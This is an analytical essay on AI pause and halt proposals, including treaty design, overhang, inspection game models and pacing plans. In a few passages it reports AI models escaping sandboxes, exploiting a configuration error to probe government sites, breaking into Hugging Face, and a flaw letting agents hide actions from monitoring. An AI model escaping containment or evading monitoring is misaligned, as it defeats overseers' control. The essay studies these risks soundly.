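The best precedent for a halt that ends is the pause on recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one organism into another. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, mainly because altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions, such as using bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. American officials issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as the feared harms failed to appear.

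The biologists could end their pause quickly because they had a specific danger in mind and a practical way to contain it, weakened bacteria, which they could test in small experiments. Nobody has an equivalent for superintelligence. If safety researchers found one, a halt would be much easier to lift, so supporters who want the halt to end eventually have a strong reason to exempt that research.

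Nuclear power shows how a restriction can persist without anyone deciding that it should. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would produce 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but their share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. No American reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023. AI Impacts attributes this mainly to regulators, who kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer profitable. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed.

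To reassure people who expect disaster if AI stops, AI Impacts points out that the American economy kept growing after reactor construction stopped. The same history gives less reassurance that a halt can be undone. Construction stopped without a ban, so lifting one could not have restarted it. When construction resumed in Georgia, the project finished years late and far over budget, partly because the industry had lost practice. A long AI halt might also become harder to reverse as researchers and investors moved to other fields.

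Germany's experience is closer to what Barnett feared. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government took the country's oldest reactors offline for what was meant to be three months. By the summer, parliament had voted to close every reactor, and the last ones shut in 2023. But Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and the government had postponed the closures only in 2010. The moratorium gave an opportunity to a movement that already existed, so it is weaker evidence that a pause creates its own support.

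One halt to nuclear testing collapsed, and a later, partial one has lasted. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, the Americans followed within weeks, and in October the Soviets exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which is still in force. Barnett cites this as a moratorium that became an indefinite ban, but the moratorium collapsed before the ban existed, and the ban was narrower because it allowed underground tests.

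Restrictions on nuclear power and nuclear testing lasted where people had a substitute. Utilities burned coal and gas, and weapons designers tested underground. Aguirre claims that weaker AI can supply nearly all the benefits people want. If he is right, people would lose little from a halt, but voters would also have little reason to end it, so it would be more likely to become permanent than if he is wrong.

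*The Futility of Prohibition* draws the opposite lesson from history. It lists inventions that were widely banned, including crossbows, electricity, vaccines and the internet, and argues that saying no to a technology is very hard. But the examples people remember tend to be bans that failed, since a technology suppressed early has few users to recall it. Most of these inventions were also much easier to make than a frontier AI model, which needs specialised chips from a handful of suppliers.

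The successful restrictions AI Impacts examined lasted about 50 years. It considers this useful evidence about a 100-year pause but much weaker evidence about a 1,000-year one. Several are still in force, so their final length is unknown.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI has already stopped and restarted some training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company tests it. OpenAI said it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

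OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it tightened its network restrictions, had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Anthropic delayed training its next model for longer, at least six weeks, but that is still short compared with any proposed treaty.

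These pauses show that a developer can stop and later restart, but they are weak evidence about whether a halt under a treaty could be undone. Each company chose when to stop and restart, and each lost ground to competitors every day it waited. A worldwide halt would remove that pressure. OpenAI also had specific faults to fix, and engineers can close a gap in a network within days. Nobody knows how long it would take to show that superintelligence is safe.

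OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had done enough. Earlier in the year, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reviewed its internal systems and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they said in October that they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Under a treaty, governments that distrust one another would probably insist on checking such repairs before anyone resumed, which would make a restart safer but much slower.

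## What dangers does a halt create while it lasts?

To enforce a worldwide halt, governments would have to inspect data centres, track chips and stop cheating, and each of these could do harm. How much depends on the terms. The most detailed proposal is the draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025, which Scher and colleagues also presented at an academic conference in 2026.

### The draft agreement

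The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The table gives the main rules.

| Part | Main rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| New training | Ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations; require approval above 10<sup>22</sup> | Stop anyone reaching superintelligence by training larger models |
| Existing models | Ban further training above 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Stop developers turning today's models into much stronger ones |
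| Chips | Move every cluster above 16 H100s to a declared site within 120 days | Prevent secret training |
| Research | Ban work that advances general AI or weakens verification | Stop better algorithms making small clusters dangerous |
| Enforcement | Use export controls and sanctions, then other means of disrupting a project | Stop outsiders and cheats |

The limits on training and chips work together. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the banned level. Developers would hand over their code and data for runs that need approval, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to agree before training began. Developers could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique would suggest somebody had broken the research ban. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of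 thousands of people have the skills for the banned research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

The treaty's technical body could exempt safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving cars. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues think even five years might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, so they want an agreement that could last much longer. Their suggested conditions for lifting the halt include a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and a single development project under international monitoring.

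### Halts that hold and halts that fail

Bostrom's 2026 paper lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He describes how each might happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. A campaign could cause five of them even without a halt. It might lead to clumsy regulation that slows useful products without addressing the real dangers. It might also draw governments' attention to AI's strategic value, radicalise some of its followers, provoke companies into sidelining safety researchers, or lose credibility if no disaster comes.

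Most of the other dangers depend on whether the halt holds. A halt holds if nobody trains more capable AI until governments agree to lift it. It fails if important countries stay out, if someone cheats successfully, or if the agreement collapses. Strict enforcement makes failure less likely but increases the danger of war and oppression. Defenders of a halt therefore cannot consistently assume that enforcement will be both strict enough to stop every cheat and mild enough to threaten nobody.

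### Overhang

Overhang could make ending a halt dangerous as well as harder to agree on. Developers would have years of new chips and algorithms to use at once, so they might improve AI much faster than if nobody had stopped, and people would have had no chance to get used to the intermediate systems.

The economist Li Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives some idea of the size of this effect. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, and that quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of research. In the model, takeoff runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The next table shows what his formulas imply for a pause at the start of takeoff.

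| Length of pause | Growth in computing power | Takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18 months |
| 12 months | 4-fold | 11 months |
| 24 months | 16-fold | 6.5 months |
| 36 months | 64-fold | 3.6 months |

Gan nevertheless finds that longer pauses are much safer. In his scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if two countries race and 2.3% if both pause for 36 months. He assumes that safety research continues during the pause and that what people learn will protect them from every later model. But he assigns the same risk to each step in capability however quickly the steps come. This leaves out the main worry about overhang, that people would have too little time to notice a mistake and correct it.

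The low figure also depends on the assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk is 79% if both countries pause for 24 months, compared with 99% if they race.

Governments could reduce the overhang by raising the training limit gradually when they end the halt. The MIRI draft's ban on research would also slow the development of better algorithms. Companies might buy fewer chips if they expected the halt to last, although they would still want chips to run existing models. Overhang therefore seems most dangerous if the agreement collapses suddenly, because nobody would then control how fast developers used their chips.

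### Secret, military and less careful projects

A halt that binds only careful developers might move dangerous work to others instead of stopping it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt in the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before developers in another country caught up.

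Bostrom also worries that a halt might exempt national security work. Armed forces might then take over frontier development, with more emphasis on weapons, less public scrutiny and perhaps less competent safety work. A halt with this exemption could easily be worse than no halt. The MIRI limits would bind governments as well as companies, so a government that wanted a military project would have to violate them.

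Governments have cheated on weapons treaties before. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran a large weapons programme for about 20 years. That treaty had no inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and inspectors monitor more than 700 declared facilities. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired nuclear weapons, as did North Korea, which joined and later left. This is a good record for arms control, but Scher and colleagues say a halt on AI would fail with even one exception.

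Large training runs are harder to hide from inspectors than biological weapons because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, but this may not stay true.

### When would countries want to stop?

Countries have less reason to cheat on a halt if stopping serves their own interests. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the United States and China need not be in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that lost control of superintelligence would suffer along with its rival. Critics of a halt often say the two countries are in one, meaning that each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

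In the paper's model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. Racing raises a country's chance of winning, but a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. Loss of control is worth −C to both countries, so a larger C means they fear it more. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a case where the winner takes everything and the better-placed country usually wins.

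| Position of the countries | C | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | Below 1.6 | Both race |
| Evenly matched | 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause, or both race |
| Evenly matched | Above 8.9 | Both pause |
| One has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice | Below 1.4 | Both race |
| One has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice | 1.4 to 3.6 | The leader pauses and the follower races |
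| One has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice | Above 3.6 | Both pause |

Evenly matched countries with a C between 1.6 and 8.9 will each pause if they expect the other to, and race if they don't, so the result depends on trust. When one country is clearly ahead, the follower is harder to persuade to pause, because racing is its best chance of winning. Pausing is easier to sustain if the winner gains less, or if nobody is sure who would win.

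These thresholds look fairly low, since many people would say that extinction is far more than nine times as bad as losing to a rival. But governments don't act as if they believe this. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on the same model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing. One likely reason is that officials don't believe the 15% figure, which Roussel and colleagues chose based on expert surveys that give widely varying answers.

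The model also understates the drawbacks of pausing. Pausing there means developing with the greatest possible care, so a country that pauses can still win the race. If two evenly matched countries both pause, each has a 50% chance of reaching superintelligence first, with no risk. That describes careful development better than a halt during which nobody builds superintelligence for decades. The countries also choose only once, so neither can cheat later or respond to cheating. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Aguirre, who campaigns for a halt, co-wrote it.

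Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear loss of control, citing opinion polls, the 2023 open letter and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence of public concern but weaker evidence about governments, given that President Trump opposed any restriction on superintelligence in November 2026.

### Does verification get harder over time?

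Even if two countries both want a halt, each needs time to respond if the other cheats. Gan argues that this time shrinks as the halt goes on. In his main example, the leader is six months ahead when both countries stop. The gap between their AI systems stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so a follower that cheated could catch up faster. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the halt, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

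Inspectors would have to find the cheating before the follower caught up, so they would need to look harder every year. In the example, each country gets 2.5 from a halt that both respect, before paying for inspections, and 1 from a race. A country that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2, and one that inspectors catch in time gets 1, because its rival restarts. Inspectors can deter cheating if they have a 32% chance of catching it in time, since a cheat would then expect

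0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 = 2.5

which is no better than complying. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for inspections, because that is all it gains from the halt. At the cost Gan assumes, inspections become too expensive once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens after about 19 months of halt. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last about 32 months, and if they cost twice as much, it can't start. Two months' delay in responding to a cheat cuts the 19 months to about 11.

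Gan says these inputs illustrate a mechanism and do not predict how long a treaty would last. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than the dates. If the direction is right, a halt lasting decades would require much cheaper inspections or governments that value the halt much more. Gan finds that requiring both countries to do the same safety research would extend the agreement to about 25 months, because both would then value the halt more.

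Close rivals find it hardest to reach an agreement. In the example, a follower six months behind the leader but with as much computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, so the two could never reach an agreement.

Deterrence also leaves cheaters a higher chance of success than supporters of a halt might accept. At the minimum level of inspection needed to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take nearly eight times as much inspection, more than four times what either country would pay for. Someone who thinks a single case of successful cheating could mean extinction would want the stronger protection.

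The treaty could slow this process by limiting chip production, since catch-up time in the model falls only because computing power grows. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, and they think a cheater might then take a decade or more to build what it needed. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, which makes the halt less of a sacrifice but harder to sustain.

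### Enforcement and war

If a government believes that a rival is secretly close to building a superintelligence that would kill everyone, it may think almost any attack justified. The MIRI draft could encourage such fears. Under its definitions, governments would presume that any unauthorised development above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that even one superintelligence built by a country outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. Moving chips to declared sites would also make them easier to disable.

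Attacks on suspected weapons programmes have had very different results. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 without starting a wider war. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely over weapons it turned out not to have, while inspectors were still looking for them. The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, so an attack by one on the other's data centres would be far more dangerous than either.

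Good inspections would reduce the risk of acting on a false suspicion, and the draft includes a process for settling disputes before anyone uses force. As in Gan's model, a country could also respond to cheating by restarting its own development, which would avoid a war but bring back the race.

But the threat to restart may not be believable. At the 80% risk from racing that Gan uses in his own scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. The threat becomes believable only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less deadly. The more a government fears AI, the less convincingly it can threaten to resume building it, which leaves force as the alternative. This is a serious problem for an agreement among governments that fear AI as much as MIRI does.

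The risk that a halt leads to war counts against it only to the extent that it exceeds the same risk in a race. A race could also start a war, because a country that expected its rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI might strike first. No comparable halt exists from which to estimate the difference.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Enforcing a halt would give governments new powers, which they might later misuse. Under the MIRI draft, they would know where all the large clusters were and who had the skills to do the banned research. The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. Countries outside the agreement would need supervision to own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence. Bostrom fears that such strong controls could push the world towards totalitarianism.

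At first, inspectors would need to watch few ordinary people, since hardly anyone owns 16 H100s. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that 100 high-end gaming graphics cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s, so 16 H100s equal about 48 gaming cards. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the limit would have to fall to about five gaming cards after two years, and to less than one after four, to give the same protection.

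Progress in training one model across many separate sites would make this worse, because clusters too small to be counted could work together. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), even a little progress of this kind could require very invasive monitoring.

This explains why the draft restricts research, although it describes such restrictions as normally a bad idea. If the research ban works, governments can watch tens of thousands of specialists and leave home computers alone, but if it fails, they must either police millions of homes or let the halt collapse. Democracies would probably find it easier to let the halt collapse.

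Scher and colleagues answer that continuing would concentrate power far more than a halt would. They think a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and that between one and ten people might control it. If those people could control it, they would hold more concentrated power than any inspection agency could. This argument is less persuasive to someone who expects many companies and countries to have similar AI systems, because then nobody would dominate, whereas a halt would certainly create a central authority.

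Governments could limit the danger by restricting inspectors to chips and a narrow list of research topics, and by publishing what they did. They already inspect nuclear sites with little effect on ordinary citizens. Such safeguards protect people mainly while the governments enforcing them stay democratic, and China, one of the two countries that would lead the agreement, is not a democracy.

### Living longer with existing dangers

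A halt would also leave people exposed for longer to pandemics, nuclear war and existing AI systems. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computing power than the MIRI limit allows. Anyone can download many of them, and no treaty could recall them all. People could keep using them for fraud, hacking or weapons research, while the halt held back more advanced AI that might have helped to defend against such uses.

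A halt might help defenders against hacking, because attackers' tools would stop improving while companies repaired their systems. It offers less help against biological weapons, which may be much easier to make than to defend against.

Bostrom adds that because investors now expect AI to bring rapid growth, a halt could cause a recession and make people more pessimistic about the future. If people came to think that one group could gain only at another's expense, they might become more hostile to each other. A recession would hurt, but economies usually recover.

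### Loss of credibility

An uneventful halt could make voters less willing to support another. Campaigners could also lose credibility if they demand a halt, governments refuse and no disaster follows.

There is some evidence about what happens to campaigners when a call for a halt is ignored and no catastrophe follows. More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asking for a pause. Neither a pause nor a catastrophe followed, yet the institute's 2025 statement has drawn roughly twice as many signatures. The ignored letter did not obviously discredit its organisers, though AI also became much more capable in the meantime, and support might have grown faster without the earlier request. Warnings that named a date for the disaster would probably damage campaigners' reputations more.

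### Trying to halt and succeeding

Much of the case for a halt compares a world in which everyone stops with one in which nobody does. But a government or a campaigner can only choose to attempt a halt. Let s be the chance that the attempt produces a halt that holds, and let f be the amount by which a failed attempt raises the risk of catastrophe. If we ignore the cost of delay, an attempt lowers the overall risk only when

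s(p − q) > (1 − s)f

Suppose a successful halt would lower the risk by 10 percentage points (p − q, as before) and a failed attempt would raise it by 2. The attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in six. If a failed attempt would raise the risk by 10 points instead, the chance has to be above one half. Someone can therefore believe that a successful halt would be excellent and still oppose attempting one.

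It isn't obvious that a failed attempt at a halt would do net harm. Bostrom notes that calls for a pause might lead to more money for safety research, which politicians could offer as an easier alternative. The harm also depends on how the attempt fails. A campaign that never persuades a government leaves chips and research where they were, while an agreement that collapses after ten years could leave a large overhang and two governments that no longer trust each other. The staged approach that MIRI suggests would make failure less harmful, because its early measures could be useful even if the rest never followed.

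### Which dangers could be permanent?

Recoverable harms make a halt more harmful overall, but only permanent harms directly weaken the argument that halting by mistake is easier to recover from than continuing by mistake.

| Danger | Most likely when the halt | How it could become permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Overhang | Collapses suddenly | The jump in capability leads to loss of control |
| Secret or careless projects | Fails to cover everyone | Somebody builds superintelligence unsafely |
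| War | Meets cheating, or suspicion of it | A nuclear war from which civilisation never recovers |
| Concentrated power | Holds for a long time | A dictatorship that nobody can remove |
| Background risk | Holds for a long time | Extinction from another cause, such as an engineered pandemic |
| Recession or lost credibility | Holds or fails | Only indirectly, by weakening later protection |

Overhang and secret projects could end in the same catastrophe that a halt is meant to prevent. They make halting worse than continuing only if they add more risk than the halt removes. War and dictatorship are a different problem for supporters of a halt, because a halt could cause them even if AI would have been safe.

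A dictatorship enforcing a halt would at least have to rule without superintelligence. Its leaders would grow old, its officials could turn against it, and people have overthrown dictatorships before. The dictatorship would become much harder to remove if it used its control of the world's chips to build superintelligence for itself, and the governments running the inspections would be best placed to do so.

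## Would a slower pace or a later pause do as well?

Many of these dangers arise because a halt stops everyone for a long time, so it matters whether something milder would make AI nearly as safe. Most comparisons so far have been between a halt and unrestricted development, but a halt also has to be better than the best alternative, which is a harder test.

Suppose that unrestricted development carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, that a ten-year halt would lower it to 10%, and that slowing development by two years would lower it to 13%. Compared with unrestricted development, the halt removes one percentage point of risk for each year of delay. Compared with slowing down, it removes three more points but adds eight more years of delay, which is less than 0.4 points a year. Someone who counts only people alive today, and expects superintelligence to prevent every death, should accept a year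 of delay only if it removes at least about 0.8 points of risk. That person should therefore prefer slowing down to the halt, and the halt to unrestricted development. Someone who accepts Bostrom's 2003 argument should still choose the halt, because three points of risk matter far more to them than eight years of delay.

### Proposals to slow development

Pacing means slowing frontier development, or capping its risk, without stopping it. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing. Amodei (2026) took up the idea that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and he expects that progress would still seem fast.

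The Anthropic co-founder changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors and because of the break-in at Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his fear that within six to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believes that one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an agreement with authoritarian governments.

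Elon Musk endorsed the essay but suggested that research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He said that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This would do little about the danger that worries Amodei, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a company's internal test.

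Pacing may be no easier to agree on than a halt. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the executives' appeals and Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Some supporters of a halt think pacing would also achieve too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that careful safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that care can make the risks of much stronger systems very small.

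The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) sets out more specific rules in four options for American law.

| Option | Example of the rule | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers | That nobody trains or improves frontier models |
| Compute floors | At least 70% goes to customers and 25% to published safety research | How companies divide their computing power |
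| Lagged research models | AI may assist AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier | Which models researchers use |
| Monthly risk cap | Each company's activities carry less than a 1% existential risk a month | Outside assessors' estimates of the risk |

The group would start with the pause as a stopgap because it is the simplest to enforce. It thinks the US government could impose one almost immediately. Governments would then move to either the floors or the lag, and eventually to the risk cap, which the group considers ideal if competent people run it.

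A required minimum for safety research is hard to enforce because auditors can't easily tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would then share the improvements with its competitors.

The lag on research models is attractive when nobody knows how fast takeoff will be. The faster AI improves, the further a nine-month-old model falls behind the newest one, and the more the rule slows research. If AI improves slowly, the rule changes little. People who disagree about takeoff speed could therefore all accept it. They would find a halt harder to agree on, because it is just as restrictive if takeoff would have been slow.

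All four options have a time limit if only the United States adopts them. The group estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn from American models. It thinks an international agreement could buy years, perhaps decades. Anyone who believes safety research needs ten years must therefore want an international agreement, whether for a halt or for slow development.

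It may also be possible to reduce the risk without slowing development. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a company that takes computing power for safety research from its customers rather than from its other research. In the main scenario, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of services during takeoff. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Among the rules Gan tested, slowing development as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point unless customers gave up more services. Even so, few people would consider a 51% risk acceptable.

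### A short pause at the end

Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He recommends that developers move quickly until they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then pause before deploying it widely. His argument depends on when safety research makes the most progress.

In his simpler timing model, safety research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk each year. In the fuller version, he divides the time into phases. Before the system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors and don't know which design will matter, so he expects moderate progress. Once it exists, they can examine the actual system, test how it fails while slowly raising its abilities, and use it to help with the research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". It might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast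 progress. Progress would then return to its earlier rate for several years, as the easier problems ran out, and finally become very slow.

A pause just after the system is ready removes more risk per month than a pause at any other time. For a wide range of starting risks, Bostrom finds that the best pause lasts months or a few years. If people can also choose how quickly to get the system ready, he often finds that they should speed up. In one of his examples, people launch a system after 1.3 years that would otherwise have taken five years to arrive.

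The table below illustrates the effect with simple numbers. Research on the finished system cuts the remaining risk by 39% in the first three months, by another 39% over the next year, and by about 10% a year after that. The calculation counts only the remaining years of people now alive and does not discount later years.

| Risk when the system is ready | Best pause if 2.5% of people die each year | Best pause if 0.8% do |
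|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 months | 15 months |
| 20% | 15 months | about 2 years |
| 50% | 15 months | about 11 years |
| 80% | about 5 years | about 16 years |

The middle column uses the death rate in Bostrom's model, and the last column uses the world average. With the world average, the short pause is still worthwhile only if the system is already fairly safe when developers finish it. The longest pauses would end sooner if progress almost stopped after several years, as Bostrom expects, but people would then launch a system that was still very dangerous.

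The advice also works only if somebody can stop at the right moment. The leading companies are a few months apart, so none of them could pause alone for long. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were nearly level, the two governments might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that the biggest data centres were idle. This is more modest than a treaty lasting decades, but the governments would have to negotiate it when both were close to a decisive technology, which seems the worst time to ask either to wait.

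Governments could prepare earlier. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They argue that some measures would reduce risk with little effect on innovation. Such preparation would also make a halt easier, so supporters of a halt have no reason to oppose it unless it replaces action. That could happen, according to the AI Futures Project, because people who plan to wait for a particular milestone may change their minds, or may agree that AI has reached it only after it has passed a more dangerous one.

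### A pause at the start

Bostrom's model leaves out the danger that the finished system poses while people study it. This danger is central to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which uses an 18-month takeoff.

Gan separates two sources of danger. A model is dangerous for as long as it is in use, because each month gives it new opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model is also dangerous, because nobody yet knows its properties, and this danger is the same however slowly developers proceed. Slower development therefore prolongs the danger from existing models without reducing the danger from building stronger ones. It makes AI safer overall only if people learn enough in the extra time.

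The 75% risk in the main scenario corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole takeoff. A month of safety research at the usual level adds 0.086 to a stock of knowledge and removes about 8% of all the hazard still to come. This is where the 0.117 saved by a month's pause at the start of takeoff comes from:

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117

where 0.002 is the hazard from the existing model during that month. The first part of the sum shrinks during takeoff and the second part grows, until a pause after about month 16 does more harm than good.

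Gan's scenario differs most from Bostrom's at the end of development, when the finished system has a hazard of about 0.6 a month from use alone, or a 45% chance of catastrophe in a single month. Nobody would recommend a year's pause at that level of risk. If researchers could keep the system contained, as Bostrom assumes, the hazard should be far lower during a pause than in ordinary use. A late pause is therefore attractive only to people who trust the containment. OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated test in July 2026, which is a reason to doubt it, though a developer expecting a dangerous system would presumably be more careful.

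Gan then examines a policy of learning first, in which a company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research and trains nothing more capable. It then develops AI along its original path, a year late. Its stock of chips has quadrupled by then, so it can match the original speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the main scenario assumes. If research is as productive as assumed, the chance falls to 2%.

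Customers would get nothing for the whole 30 months. Normal service would resume after takeoff, which limits their loss over five years to 13% of the value of the services they would have had. Another version gives customers 39% of the computing power after 7.5 months of learning. This reduces the five-year loss to 4.1% and leaves an 8% risk if safety research is as productive as assumed.

Learning first is in effect a one-year halt by one developer, with a fixed end date. It supports the view that the benefits of an early stop can far outweigh its drawbacks, but gives much less support to a halt with no end date. In Gan's model, the pause is limited to a year only because a rival would otherwise catch up. If a worldwide agreement removed that rival, a longer pause would be safer. With safety research at its usual level, the same formula gives a 40% risk after a one-year pause and about 18%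 after a two-year pause.

These figures are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and gave its numbers as an example. It also guessed that strict risk assessments could cut the 75% risk to 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how productive safety research must be. So the model can't be evidence that safety research is this productive, because Gan assumed that it was.

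### What can people learn from weaker systems?

Bostrom and Gan disagree mostly about how productive safety research is before and after dangerous systems exist. The next table applies Gan's formula to a one-year pause at the start of takeoff, assuming a 75% risk if nobody pauses.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk after a year's pause |
|---|---|
| Zero | 76% |
| A tenth of the assumed figure | 72% |
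| Half | 57% |
| As assumed | 40% |
| Twice | 17% |

An early pause does little harm even if research achieves nothing, because the models at the start of takeoff are not very dangerous. A month's research needs to remove only about 0.2% of the later hazard to be worthwhile on safety grounds. But a pause that lowers the risk from 75% to 72% would be a poor use of the world's willingness to pause, especially if governments could get only one.

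Waiting may be better because researchers may learn faster from more capable models, and because some of what they learn from early models may not apply to later ones. Gan tests both possibilities by comparing different starting dates for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its research computing power into safety. If research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, starting at once is still best. If half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start is two months in, but the improvement is negligible. If both are true, the best time to start is just after nine months, and the final risk is 27% instead of 30%. In these tests, starting somewhat early raises the final risk very little.

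The windfall Bostrom expects might be much greater than a threefold improvement, and it might come suddenly. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is at preventing catastrophes, so neither view has much direct support.

Amodei thinks that studying alignment in 2023 was like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, as Brittney Ball paraphrases him in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). He therefore considers the 2023 call for a pause premature. He describes current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right about both 2023 and now, safety research became enormously more productive in three years, which is some evidence for Bostrom's view. It is also an argument for pausing now, while researchers have so much to learn from existing models.

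At every stage until models become too dangerous to study, someone could correctly argue that the next models will teach us more than the present ones. But researchers only need a model informative enough for their current problems. If they have several years of useful work to do on today's systems, the chance to learn more from stronger systems is not a good reason to build them yet. Evidence that research on today's systems was running out of useful results would be a much better reason.

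The AI Futures Project takes a position between the two. It would slow development most in the later stages of takeoff, because by then stronger AI could help with alignment and hurrying would be more dangerous. It is confident that governments should pace development aggressively once AI can automate programming, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing would help today, but all want moderate pacing now, partly as practice.

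Gan finds that early measures are more dependable than late ones. Across ten versions of how safety research might work, the compute floors lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 points, and a pause that moved computing power into safety research early on lowered it by 21 to 68. The effect of the lag on research models ranged from a 36-point reduction to a 12-point increase. It can raise the risk because it adds time at the end, when existing models are most dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, even the floors would raise the risk, by about 5 points. A slower pace is therefore not always a safe compromise between a halt and full speed.

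### Speed limits and risk caps

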